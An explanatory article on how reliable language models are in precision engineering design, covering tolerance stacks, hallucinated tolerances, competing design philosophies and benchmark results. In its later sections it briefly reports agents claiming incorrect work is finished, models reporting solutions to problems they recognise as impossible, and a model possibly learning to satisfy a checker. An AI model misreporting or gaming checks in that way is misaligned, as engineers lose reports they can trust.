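# Reliability of Language Models in Precision Engineering Design

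## What precision design demands and how a language model produces an answer

Precision engineering deals with parts and machines whose dimensions must consistently fall within very small limits. Jet-engine components, fuel injectors, medical implants, camera lenses and chip-making machines all depend on it. Engineers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors, for design work. These models produce text, computer code and structured data in response to written requests. Engineers draw parts and build them as 3D models in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published uses of language models within CAD alone into six areas.

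A number in a precision design must be correct, and a colleague must be able to reproduce it and trace where it came from. Language models (models, for short) can fail to meet each of these requirements. They can invent data, answer the same question differently on two runs, and give reasons that may not show how they reached the result. Even a calculation with only three parts shows why this matters to engineers.

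### Tolerances and how they add up

No process makes a part at exactly its nominal size, so a drawing gives each dimension a tolerance, the deviation from nominal that the designer will accept. IEEE's overview *Precision Engineering* grades machining by the ratio of tolerance to dimension: 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ for conventional machining, 10⁻⁵ for precision machining, and 10⁻⁶ and below for ultraprecision machining. For a part 30 mm long, a tolerance of 0.030 mm is at the loose end of the conventional range, and precision machining would mean about 0.0003 mm. Designers don't simply ask for the tightest tolerance, because tighter tolerances make parts more expensive and leave fewer of them usable.

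Even some mass-produced parts have tight tolerances. *Design, Specification and Tolerancing of Micrometer-Tolerance Assemblies* (Swyt, 1995) gives examples from American industry, collected for the US standards institute, NIST. Ordinary engine pistons had tolerances of 7.5 to 10 micrometres (a micrometre is 0.001 mm), and manufacturers sorted fuel-injector parts into size classes of ± 0.5 micrometres. Temperature matters at this scale. A steel part 100 mm long expands by about a micrometre for each degree Celsius, so to keep thermal expansion below a tenth of a one-micrometre tolerance, a factory has to hold the temperature to better than 0.1 °C.

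For example, a housing 30.000 ± 0.010 mm deep might hold a bearing 18.000 ± 0.005 mm wide and a spacer 11.950 ± 0.005 mm wide, leaving a nominal gap of 30.000 − 18.000 − 11.950 = 0.050 mm. In this example, the gap must be between 0.025 and 0.075 mm, because the cover would squeeze the bearing if the gap were smaller and the bearing would slide about if it were larger. By the scale above, these are conventionally machined parts. The gap is sensitive to small errors because it is a small difference between large dimensions and combines the deviations of all three parts.

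Engineers call the sum of those deviations a tolerance stack. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, reviewed the ways of calculating it for Boeing. The worst-case method adds the tolerances up:

0.010 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.020 mm

The gap then ranges from 0.030 to 0.070 mm, which is inside the limits, so the design passes. If every part is within its own tolerance, every assembly will fit "with mathematical certainty", as Scholz puts it. But someone has to check every part, and in a long chain of parts each tolerance has to be tighter to leave room for the others.

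The root-sum-square method starts from the observation that three parts will rarely all be at their worst in the same direction. It squares the tolerances, adds them and takes the root:

√(0.010² + 0.005² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.012 mm

That gives a gap of about 0.038 to 0.062 mm. The narrower range holds for 99.73% of assemblies, provided that each dimension varies at random and independently of the others, follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the nominal value, and has a tolerance equal to three standard deviations. Scholz advises against simply assuming that these conditions hold. Independence matters most, because it lets a part that is slightly too long offset one that is slightly too short. But similar parts from the same machine may all deviate in the same direction, processes drift off centre, and in practice more assemblies have failed than the method predicted.

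### Checking, repeating and tracing a calculation

Comparing 0.030–0.070 mm with the required 0.025–0.075 mm is verification, which means checking that a design or calculation meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, or the calculation model, suit the real use. *Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, says verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation proves whether "the right product was done".

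A design can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the housing is aluminium, the bearing and spacer are steel, and the machine runs 40 °C hotter than the room where the inspector measured the parts. Aluminium expands more than steel, by roughly 13 millionths of its length per degree, so the gap grows by about 0.016 mm. The worst-case range moves to 0.046–0.086 mm, and its top end exceeds the upper limit. The stack calculation contained no error, but it assumed the parts were at room temperature.

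Software is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and the same software version. A spreadsheet that subtracts the three lengths is deterministic. Precision engineers also value determinism in machines. James Bryan, whose diamond-turning machines repeated their movements to about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), built a theory on the premise that there is "nothing random or probabilistic" in the behaviour of automatic machine tools, according to *Mr. James B. Bryan*, a profile by CIRP, the international academy for production engineering. *Three Dimensional Metrology*, a history of measurement work at the US standards bureau, explains why this matters in practice. Engineers can measure a machine's repeatable errors, put them in a table and have a computer correct for them, but they cannot do this with random errors. Similarly, if a program always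 returned the same wrong tolerance, somebody would find the fault once and fix it.

In an order on aircraft software, the FAA (2003), the US aviation regulator, accepted a looser meaning of "deterministic" for some tools. A tool could qualify if every possible variation in its output was demonstrably correct, but the strict meaning still applied to tools that generate the final program that runs on the aircraft. A stack program could meet the looser test if it listed the three parts in a different order each time, but not if it changed the housing tolerance from one run to the next.

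Traceability is the ability to follow each number or decision back to its source, method and software version. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines *metrological traceability* more narrowly, requiring a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" that ties a measurement to a reference. For example, a manufacturer can trace the measured depth of a finished housing through a calibrated gauge to a measurement standard, and the ± 0.010 mm on the drawing to a drawing number, a revision and the engineer who signed it. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish manufacturer of jet-engine components, calls for traceability in design work that involves a language model. It recommends that the company fix and log the versions of the model, its instructions, the tools and the inputs, and link every file to the step that produced it, so that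 a second engineer can check the work and a third approve it.

### How a model arrives at a number

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step it processes everything in its context window (its standing instructions, the user's question and whatever it has written so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks one token, and the software adds it to the text. This repeats until the rule picks the token that marks the end of the answer.

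The probabilities start out as raw scores, known as logits. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study at Trane Technologies, which uses models on data from heating and cooling equipment, give the formula that converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

In this formula, zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and τ is the temperature, which the user or the software sets. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

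Suppose a model has to complete "housing depth 30.000 ±" and has no drawing to go by. Say that only three completions are in play, with scores of 2.0 for 0.010 mm, 0.5 for 0.020 mm and 1.0 for 0.030 mm. (The scores are made up, and a real model would usually spread each number over several tokens, but the formula works the same way.)

| Temperature | ± 0.010 mm | ± 0.020 mm | ± 0.030 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
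| 1.0 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

Turning the temperature down makes the answers agree with one another. It does nothing to make them agree with the drawing. Had the highest score fallen on 0.030 mm, a low temperature would produce 0.030 mm almost every time. Freeman and colleagues decline to count temperature as a remedy for invented content for just this reason: it cannot repair associations that are missing from the model, out of date or wrong. (Nor does the lowest setting guarantee identical runs, since the hardware and software that serve the model can add variation of their own.)

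The value 0.030 mm can get a high score because training rewards a model for giving high probability to the token that came next in its training text, whether or not the statement is true of a particular housing. Freeman and colleagues point out that, without an authoritative source in the context window, a model can infer a component's tolerance from which words and numbers tend to occur together. The result is a hallucination, which is invented content, such as a material property, a clause of a standard or a tolerance, that neither the sources nor the facts support. A mistake in the subtraction would be a different kind of error. Hallucinations tend to look right because they follow the conventions of the field, and ± 0.030 mm is a plausible tolerance for a part of this size.

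Many current models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before or with the answer. The practice began with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to break a problem into steps. Zhang and colleagues report notable gains from it on complex mathematical problems, and developers then trained models to reason this way. Pradas Gómez and colleagues describe a weakness of ordinary generation, which is that all later tokens build on the first ones, so the answer rarely changes direction. The "thinking mode" that OpenAI's o1 model brought to the public in September 2024 provides a scratchpad, and training rewards self-criticism in it, so the model can drop a bad start before it commits to an answer. The trace still consists of sampled tokens, so a line such as "housings of this type are normally bored to ± 0.030 mm" is generated the same way as the tolerance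 in the answer and need not come from any document.

Models can also call tools. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes into the context window for the next step. Given access to the company's drawings, a model could request the housing's record and receive ± 0.010 mm. Supplying authoritative data for the model to base its answer on is called grounding. A model could also pass an invented figure to a tolerance-stack program, which would calculate correctly from that figure but return a stack that is wrong for the actual housing. Pradas Gómez and colleagues adopt a definition of an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools may be deterministic, but the model still chooses which tool to call, what values to pass and when to stop, and the software samples those choices like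 any other text.

### One invented tolerance

If a model writes ± 0.030 mm for the housing where the drawing has ± 0.010 mm, the worst-case stack becomes 0.030 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.040 mm, the gap runs from 0.010 to 0.090 mm, and the design fails, even though the arithmetic is correct. An engineer who trusts the result will start to redesign a sound part, and will find that the design fails even with a perfect bearing and a perfect spacer, because the housing alone now uses more than the 0.025 mm available on either side. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the drawing had ± 0.030 mm and the model wrote ± 0.010 mm, a bad design would pass.

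| Housing tolerance | Worst-case gap | Verdict | Root-sum-square gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.010 mm | 0.030–0.070 mm | passes | 0.038–0.062 mm | passes |
| ± 0.020 mm | 0.020–0.080 mm | fails | 0.029–0.071 mm | passes |
| ± 0.030 mm | 0.010–0.090 mm | fails | 0.019–0.081 mm | fails |

The worst-case verdict reverses once the housing tolerance exceeds ± 0.015 mm, which is five micrometres from the true value. Under root-sum-square, it reverses at about ± 0.024 mm. The two methods disagree at ± 0.020 mm, so a model that switches between them without reporting it can reverse the verdict even when the tolerance doesn't change. A reviewer therefore needs a record of both the method and the number.

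Variation between runs can reverse the verdict. With the made-up scores above and a temperature of 1.0, the model writes ± 0.010 mm in 63% of runs and a larger tolerance in the other 37%. Two engineers who ask the same question and both apply the worst-case method will then get opposite verdicts 47% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, they will still disagree about one time in four. Each sees a tidy calculation with a clear conclusion, so neither has a reason to run it again.

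A careful reviewer could not tell from the answer alone which version is right. Both contain a plausible tolerance and correct sums, and the only way to choose between them is to look at the drawing, which neither cites. Without a source, the reviewer can't tell that ± 0.010 mm is the correct tolerance. For such cases, Freeman and colleagues propose checking whether an expert in the field could trace the answer's main claims back to the material the model received.

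This conflicts with ordinary engineering practice, which mostly checks for calculation errors. Verification takes the ± 0.030 mm as given and correctly reports a failure. Repeating the calculation should expose a mistake, but it may introduce a different input instead. The written justification may be fluent without tracing the number to any source.

Real designs contain many more numbers than this one, and each additional number makes an error somewhere more likely. If each item in an output is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n are correct is pⁿ. For ten items at 90% accuracy, that is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so about two lists in three contain at least one error. Even the small gap calculation involves eight figures (three nominal sizes, three tolerances, two limits), and at 90% accuracy each, the chance that all eight are right is about 43%.

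The formula pⁿ is only a guide, because a model's errors are not independent. If the model misreads a drawing at the start, everything that depends on that reading will also be wrong. Freeman and colleagues therefore call the formula an "intuition pump" and say that the true chance of a clean output can be lower or higher. Their claim that the chance falls when errors cluster needs a qualification. A cascade of errors lowers the chance if it makes later items less accurate than they would have been on their own. But if each item's overall accuracy stays at 90%, clustering raises the chance. For example, if all ten items in a list depend on one reading of the drawing, nine lists in ten will be entirely right and the tenth will be entirely wrong. The average number of errors per list is still one, as it would be if the errors were independent.

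The two patterns require different amounts of checking. When the errors come all together, a reviewer can identify the bad list by checking any one tolerance against its drawing. When a list of ten has one error, checking three tolerances at random finds it only 30% of the time. Freeman and colleagues did not measure which pattern their model's errors followed, and an engineer who does not know the pattern has to check all ten.

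## Four views of where a language model belongs in precision design

An engineer who doesn't want to check every number can instead limit what the model may do, but engineers disagree about where to set the limit. In the housing example, some would keep language models out of the work and have a program look up ± 0.010 mm and add up the tolerance stack. Others would let a model find the drawing and start the stack program, but never do the sum itself. A more permissive group would let the model suggest a new tolerance, as long as an independent check can reject it. The most permissive expect that a good enough model, given the drawing and a procedure, will produce an answer engineers can use. Several advocates sell products based on the view they defend.

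### Rules written as code, with no language model

Engineers automated design long before language models existed. In knowledge-based engineering, specialists turn what a company knows about a product and how to make it into rules that a program can run. Computational engineering is a related, more recent approach. Fabbaloo's *LEAP71 to Develop 3D Printable Starship-Class Rocket Engines Using Noyron Platform* (2025) describes it as writing an algorithm that generates variants of a design from different inputs. LEAP 71, a company in the United Arab Emirates, uses a program called Noyron to design rocket engines this way.

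Lin Kayser, co-founder of LEAP 71, argued against language models in an interview with 3D ADEPT Media (2026). ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question, which Kayser calls unacceptable for engineering: "You wouldn't want to fly on an airplane designed by a non-deterministic system." LEAP 71's design software, Noyron, is deterministic, so engineers only have to fix a fault once. Each part carries an identifier that encodes the program version and the input specification, and an engineer can step through the code to see why a wall is 5 mm thick. Kayser adds that human designers often can't explain such a choice, except to say that it looked right.

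Kayser (2024), in *On Tribal Knowledge, LLMs and Computational Knowledge in Engineering*, calls what language models absorb "tribal knowledge", meaning implicit facts and rules that nobody has yet organised. Kayser describes this knowledge as extremely powerful, but contrasts it with formulas and code, whose terms have exact meanings and which a machine can execute. On this view, a tolerance that a model recalls from its training may well be right, but nobody has put the reason for it into a form that a colleague could check.

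Kayser says that LEAP 71 began test-firing its engines in June 2025, then tested a new one every four weeks, and that every one worked. This is good evidence that explicit rules can produce working hardware, but it doesn't compare the method with engineers who use language models, and it comes from a company that makes its money from the method. IGC Publishing (2025) points out this vested interest and expects computational engineering to be a versatile tool that won't suit every situation. Kayser's standard is also stricter than the meaning of "deterministic" that the FAA accepted for some aircraft tools.

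The main objection is that long chains of rules break when their inputs change. Pradas Gómez and colleagues explain that knowledge-based systems need their concepts and geometric building blocks defined in advance, so the automation stops if a customer delivers a file with new column names or different units. A company can add rules to cover the new case, but this makes the system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. The alternative, having an expert patch each case by hand, is slow and leaves the company dependent on that person. Pradas Gómez and colleagues conclude that the approach is rarely viable in detailed design and certification, where formats and methods keep changing.

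They also dispute the claim about traceability. The people who write the rules are usually not the engineers who use them, and those users describe the rule chains as black boxes, even though every rule is explicit. Bekele (2026) recounts in *GeoMCP* that the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s were also hard to maintain, partly because developers struggled to turn experts' knowledge into software and partly because design codes kept changing. Bekele, like Pradas Gómez and colleagues, proposes a system that includes a language model, so they all have a reason to stress these failures. LEAP 71 is also less exposed to them than most, because it writes the rules, runs them and tests the hardware itself, which a supplier whose input files come from several engine manufacturers can't do.

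### Models that run tools, and tools that calculate

Bekele works on soil and rock mechanics at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. In SINTEF's *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, Bekele argues that an engineer can trace an AI system's mathematics to a published standard, verify which equations it used, and defend the output in a design review, provided that the language model never does the mathematics.

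In an example from Bekele, an engineer asks for the load that the soil under a foundation can carry, calculated by Meyerhof's method. The model writes code that contains a term from Terzaghi's method instead, and the code runs and returns a plausible number with no sign of an error. GeoMCP prevents this by storing each method as a "method card", a readable file that lists the formulas, units, assumptions, limits of use and published sources. The model chooses the card, fills in the inputs and interprets the result. A deterministic program evaluates the card, rejects equations whose units don't match, and returns every intermediate value. An engineer who runs the same card by hand with the same inputs gets the same number.

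This division of labour also addresses the complaint about brittle rules. Pradas Gómez and colleagues, who use it for jet-engine parts, give the model the tasks that break scripts, such as reading a procedure or handling a file in an unexpected format. Software that the company has already verified still does the calculations, and the model replaces only the fragile connections between these programs.

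The objection is that a correct calculation can start from a wrong input, and the model chooses the input. Bekele's test case uses the European Commission's worked example for foundation design, which gives the groundwater depth as 1.5 m in its text and 2.5 m in a figure. Only the figure's value reproduces the published results, but GeoMCP would calculate correctly from either. In *RocketAgent*, He, Mao and colleagues (2026) note a related problem in long projects, where a valid calculation may use an operating point that the team has since revised.

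The model also chooses the method. Bekele reports that models without guidance tend to go straight to computation, often without checking whether the method suits the site. To address this, GeoMCP has the model first load a written procedure with instructions to classify the problem before calculating. Because the procedure is just more text in the context window, it makes a sensible choice more likely but can't guarantee one. The engineer does get a record of the method and inputs, so a reviewer who knows the site can challenge specific choices.

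### Models that propose, and checkers that decide

If a check is good enough, it shouldn't matter where a design came from. Chip designers are well placed to make this argument because they can often prove mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. At a panel recorded in *Revolution or Hype?* (2025), Rolf Drechsler, who spoke about correctness in safety-critical chips, proposed using language models for the creative step and deterministic formal methods to validate the result. One speaker held that deterministic algorithms remain irreplaceable for final sign-off. A paper from MIT extends the idea to engineering in general. It describes a single engineer who directs many agents that generate designs and who spends more of the work setting constraints, verifying and judging.

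He and colleagues write the idea as a formula for rocket thrust chambers:

Sₖ₊₁ = C[T(Sₖ)]

Sₖ is the current accepted design, T is a skill (a set procedure for one engineering task) that proposes a change, and C is the check. The check includes an engineer's approval where a change has large consequences. If a proposal fails the check, the accepted design does not change. The model plans the work, selects the next skill and determines when to return to an earlier stage, while deterministic programs do the calculations, as in GeoMCP.

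How much protection an independent checker gives also depends on the quality of the model's proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that a check accepts every good design and 5% of bad ones, and that the model keeps proposing designs until one passes. If 90% of its proposals are good, only about one accepted design in 180 will be bad. If 20% are good, about one in six will be bad, because the check receives many more bad designs for each good one. The results could be worse if the model learns from rejections how to satisfy the check.

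Writing the check is a harder problem, because competent people write different ones. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, compared two sets of equations for choosing the parts of a small line-following robot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted one set and a designer revised it, while an expert wrote the other independently. A solver then used each set to find the designs with the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload. Of the 69 designs that were best by the expert's equations, only 29 met every constraint in the other set. Of the 34 that were best by the other set, 7 met every constraint in the expert's.

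Most of the disagreement was about battery life. One set of equations counted all the energy on the battery's label, and the other counted only part of it to allow for losses. Neither choice is an arithmetic mistake, and Wilhelm and colleagues don't treat either set as the truth. Their solver verifies designs against the equations, but validating the equations requires measuring the real robot. They argue that the model should write the equations and the solver should choose the parts, because people can inspect and correct an equation before it determines any design.

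### Dependable answers from the model itself

Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus, runs P-1 AI, which sells an AI engineer called Archie. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, the host asked how anyone could accept randomness in the design of an aircraft. Eremenko replied that "humans are pretty stochastic as well". Junior engineers make mistakes and don't always repeat their own results, so engineering organisations have reviews, milestones and tests to keep a mistake from bringing down an aeroplane. Eremenko argues that Archie can join a team without any change to those procedures if its error rate is no worse than a junior engineer's. His co-founder Aleksa Gordić similarly said in IBM's *The age of physical AI* that people do rough first-order reasoning in which "the error margins are huge".

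P-1 AI trains its models on large numbers of synthetic designs, with performance figures from physics simulation, rather than relying on a general chatbot. Eremenko told Fortune that this training brings its system, Archie, to about the level of a college graduate. Archie still uses existing engineering software for detailed analysis. The company claims the model can use its own judgement in earlier steps, such as picking out the requirements that matter and estimating roughly how large a part must be.

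Other holders of this view work with general models and improve what goes into them. Freeman and colleagues aim for what they call epistemic stability, meaning results that are consistent, repeatable and defensible over many runs, and they pursue it with supplied data and narrower prompts. They give a formula that shows why the model's own accuracy matters:

P(correct) = P(V) + (1 − P(V)) × P(model)

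P(V) is the share of outputs that somebody verifies before use, and P(model) is the model's accuracy. If engineers verify 30% of outputs and the model is right 90% of the time, 7% of the outputs they use are wrong. Raising the model's accuracy to 98% cuts that to 1.4% with no extra checking. This calculation assumes that every check finds and fixes any error, which is optimistic when the wrong value looks as ordinary as ± 0.030 mm. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) takes a similar approach, combining retrieved documents with a step in which the model writes and answers questions about its own answer.

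There is also some evidence that better models are more consistent. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, found that models trained to reason step by step were up to three times as robust over repeated trials as ordinary chat models. The gap in robustness was wider than the gap in pass rates. None of the models tested passed any of the analogue chip design tasks, though these models date from early 2025.

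Wilhelm and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against relying on the model's own answer. They gave GPT-5.5 the parts catalogues and the requirements for two robots and asked it to choose the parts. None of its 30 designs could be confirmed as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts for which the catalogue lacked a necessary figure.

That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the test was strict. About half of the expert's best designs for the line-following robot failed the same equations. Still, so did 14 of the model's 15 designs for that robot. GPT-5.5 also worked without a solver or a list of the constraints, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has both. Wilhelm and colleagues further argue that, however capable the model is, some of the numbers a design needs, such as the friction in a particular drivetrain,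 are in no training text or catalogue and must be measured.

Eremenko's comparison with junior engineers depends on an error rate, which in 2025 Eremenko expected to measure in a pilot later that year. When P-1 AI (2026) announced $50 million of new funding, it placed Archie at the level of a junior mechanical and electrical engineer but gave no error rate. Even a rate equal to a junior engineer's might not be enough to justify the comparison. Ten junior engineers on ten teams will mostly make different mistakes, while ten copies of one model may all make the same one. Reviewers who can spot a novice's mistakes may also miss a model's well-worded fabrications.

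Vendors also write much of the trade press on this subject. In *Machine Design*, *What “Engineering-Grade AI” Actually Requires* (Farid, 2026) warns that most chatbots don't meet production standards and offers a test for AI tools. *Why Text-to-Geometry AI Keeps Failing on Simple Parts* (Farid, 2026) attributes the failures to training on words and images instead of physics. The magazine tags both articles with the name of Leo AI, which sells an AI product to mechanical engineers. It tags *Why AI Still Needs Engineering Judgment* (Ponceot, 2026), a list of guardrails for responsible AI use, with Aras, which sells software for managing product data. The warnings may be sound, but both companies stand to gain if engineers give up general chatbots or buy better controls.

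### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Kayser is thinking of flight hardware, while Eremenko is thinking of the first sizing of a cooling system that other people will review. Each could be right about the case they have in mind. The rest of the disagreement depends on questions that experiments can at least partly answer.

- How often do models err in design? Eremenko's argument needs this number, and so does anyone who puts a checker behind a model, since a poor proposer wears down a good check.
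- Does repetition reveal error? If a model's mistakes differ from run to run, asking twice will expose many of them. If it makes the same mistake every time, agreement between runs is false comfort.
- Is written reasoning evidence? *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) holds that every design decision must be traceable and justified, and that models give little insight into how they decide. If a reasoning trace can't fill that gap, the record has to come from the tools and their logs.
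- Does supplied data stop invention? Bekele's method and Freeman and colleagues' both assume that a model with the right document in front of it will use the number in the document.
- Who can detect a wrong design? The candidates are the model itself, a program and a person. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the first, because models that notice the impossibility may still report a solution.
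- How much testing is enough? A deterministic program needs only one run for each test input. A model that passes once may fail the next time, so its users have to decide how many passes in a row they require, and they have to start again when the supplier changes the model.

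## What language models get wrong in design tasks

A reviewer can find a wrong sum with a calculator, but not a made-up yield strength. The checks a design needs therefore depend on which mistakes models make and how often. The most detailed evidence comes from EngDesign, the benchmark that *Toward Engineering AGI* introduced in 2025. Its scores are out of date, but its worked examples still illustrate the different kinds of mistakes.

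### Six kinds of error

EngDesign labels each failed answer from three models with the errors it contains. The main labels are hallucination, missing domain knowledge, violated constraints, misapplied textbook solutions and arithmetic slips. Later studies also find a lot of misread geometry.

A model can invent the result of a calculation as easily as it can invent a material property. In one task, the model had to use a named search algorithm to find a collision-free route across a map with obstacles, for a vehicle with a minimum turning radius of 8 m, and report the route's length. OpenAI's o4-mini calculated the straight-line distance, 49.96 m, and reported it as the route length, with an estimated error of 0.05 m. It never ran the search or used the obstacles, so it invented the error estimate as well as the route length.

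Another task was to find the stiffest layout for a flat panel, using at most a quarter of the available area. Engineers solve this with an optimisation program. o4-mini took the textbook formula for the deflection of a solid beam and divided the result by 0.25, as if a quarter of the material gave a quarter of the stiffness. But a good layout puts its material along the paths that carry the load, so stiffness doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of material.

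Missing knowledge is easiest to see in a chip design task that called for an amplifier of about twenty transistors. o4-mini returned a circuit with eight, and the output isn't connected to the inputs. Violated constraints can be just as obvious. In a processor task, the instructions required every load from memory to update certain status flags, but the model's design turned that update off.

Language models can misread geometry. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to stand a table on the floor of a simulation. The table's reference point was the centre of its top, so the correct height for that point was the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used the leg length alone. With 700 mm legs and a 30 mm top, that would sink the feet 15 mm into the floor.

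An arithmetic slip would be a model that has the right depth and widths for the bearing housing but subtracts them to get a gap of 0.060 mm instead of 0.050 mm. The EngDesign team found few errors of this kind. Their complete figures for two models are:

| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
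| Textbook solution misapplied | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Arithmetic slip | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Each column adds up to 100% even though one answer could have several labels, so the percentages are shares of all the labels, not of the failed designs. Arithmetic errors made up 9.0% of the labels for o4-mini. A program that only corrected the arithmetic would remove few of these errors, although one that did the whole calculation would also have prevented the invented route length.

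The labels are judgements, and not all of them are correct. In one published example, the team marks o4-mini wrong for dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, which doesn't change the fraction's value. The table is good evidence that arithmetic was a minor problem, but not that constraint violations were more common than gaps in knowledge.

### The 2025 baseline

EngDesign has 101 tasks in nine domains, from operating systems to load-bearing structures. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85. Each remaining task comes with a reference design that meets every requirement, so an impossible task can't be the reason a model fails.

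Most design problems have many good answers, so the team scored designs by running them. In one task, the model designs a controller for a heated tank. The temperature must settle within 150 seconds and overshoot its target by no more than 10%, and the controller must meet set stability margins. The model enters its design in a fixed format, and a script simulates the tank and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. Each model tried each task three times.

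The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the time. No model did better than two in seven on the mechanical tasks, though there were only seven of them. o3's average score was 49 out of 100, so many of its failed designs met some of the requirements, but that is of little use for a part that has to meet all its tolerances.

To measure consistency, the team divided the number of tasks that a model passed in all three trials by the number that it passed at least once:

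R = N_all / N_any

Of the tasks that each model passed at least once in three tries, OpenAI's o1 passed 62% all three times, o3 passed 61%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 20%. An engineer who saw a model pass a task once could not have known whether it would pass that task every time.

o3's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If it had the same 34% chance of passing every task on every try, R would have been about 0.06. The actual value of 0.61, together with the pass rate, means that o3 passed roughly a quarter of the tasks on all three tries and failed more than half of them on all three. R excludes the tasks that a model fails every time, so a model can be highly "robust" and still fail most of its work.

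Four models also revised their designs on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its previous answer, the score, the measured performance and the log, then tried again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%, although the analogue chip designs still failed. This is a large gain, but the feedback came from the same scripts that decided whether a design passed. An engineer could expect a similar gain only with a simulation that already tests everything that matters.

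### What newer models have changed

Newer models have replaced every model in that study, and they are much better. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*, 2026) reports average scores over three runs on 85 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 14%, while its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 43%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 50.6%, although it also did part of the grading, including for its own answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3%.

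Most failures no longer come from a lack of textbook knowledge. Leading models score close to the maximum on EngTrace, a set of textbook engineering problems. In the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), they failed fewer than 1% of questions, while two small models failed over 10%. Every model in that benchmark still did worst on the design questions.

In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed only 5 of 26 tasks. This 19% pass rate is lower than o3's on EngDesign because the tasks are different, not because the models have got worse. On the 16 tasks that call for a new design, GPT-6 Astra submitted 16 valid designs, Opus 5.5 submitted 15 and GPT-6.1 Sol submitted 14, but only two from each model met the engineering criteria. A check that a file is complete and well formed would have accepted nearly all of these designs.

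Other tests of design software show a similar drop from output that runs to output that is correct. In *SimuVerity* (2026), six agents built models in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. They delivered a file in 84% of runs, a file that ran in 69%, and a sound engineering implementation in 48%. *MUSE* (2026) tested multi-part CAD assemblies, where a precision engineer would worry most about the fits. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that ran for 76% of the assemblies and gave valid geometry for 58%, but it scored only 33% on the types of interface between parts.

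Manufacturing appears to be harder for language models than CAD. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested agents in professional engineering software. The best score for CAD was 45.1, but no model exceeded 12.5 in computer-aided manufacturing, which includes planning how a machine tool will cut the part. The manufacturing category had only 16 tasks, and newer models may do better. Agents can also report incorrect work as finished, a problem that *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) measures for CAD.

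### Mechanics and spatial geometry

Gerstmayr and colleagues give the clearest account of errors that a user wouldn't notice. They had language models write simulation code from written descriptions of mechanisms, such as a slider-crank or a row of swinging spheres, and compared each simulation with an expert's version. They used 50 mechanisms made of rigid parts, each with 20 random sets of dimensions and other values, for 1,000 tests per model.

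| Check | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of the eight best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs to the end | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| Parts connected correctly | 99.2% | 88.6% |
| Motion matches the expert's | 96.1% | 77.5% |
| Masses, positions and other values match | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| Passes every check | 91.4% | 73.0% |

With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about 10% of simulations stopped with an error and another 17% ran but were wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.3% and about 8%, so almost none of its mistakes produced an error message. Some of these mistakes were harmless, because a value can differ from the expert's without changing the motion, but in nearly 4% of the tests the simulation ran to the end and the motion was wrong.

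When five open-weight models reasoned before answering, errors in where parts attach fell by about two-thirds, and errors in mass and inertia fell by about three-quarters. But two of the five, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, passed fewer tests overall when they reasoned.

Parts that bend were harder, because the model also had to build the exact 3D shape and divide it into small elements for analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 got 82.7% of 440 parts right, but only 65.4% of the 240 assemblies that used them. An assembly needed 1.83 parts on average, so the formula pⁿ predicts that about 71% of assemblies (0.827^1.83) would have all their parts right, and 70.8% did. The close match is partly luck, since some parts were much harder than others, but it shows how quickly errors in individual parts add up, even in small assemblies. Models had particular trouble putting chamfers (bevels) on the correct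 edges. Claude Opus 4.8 never produced a correct version of one bearing block that needed them.

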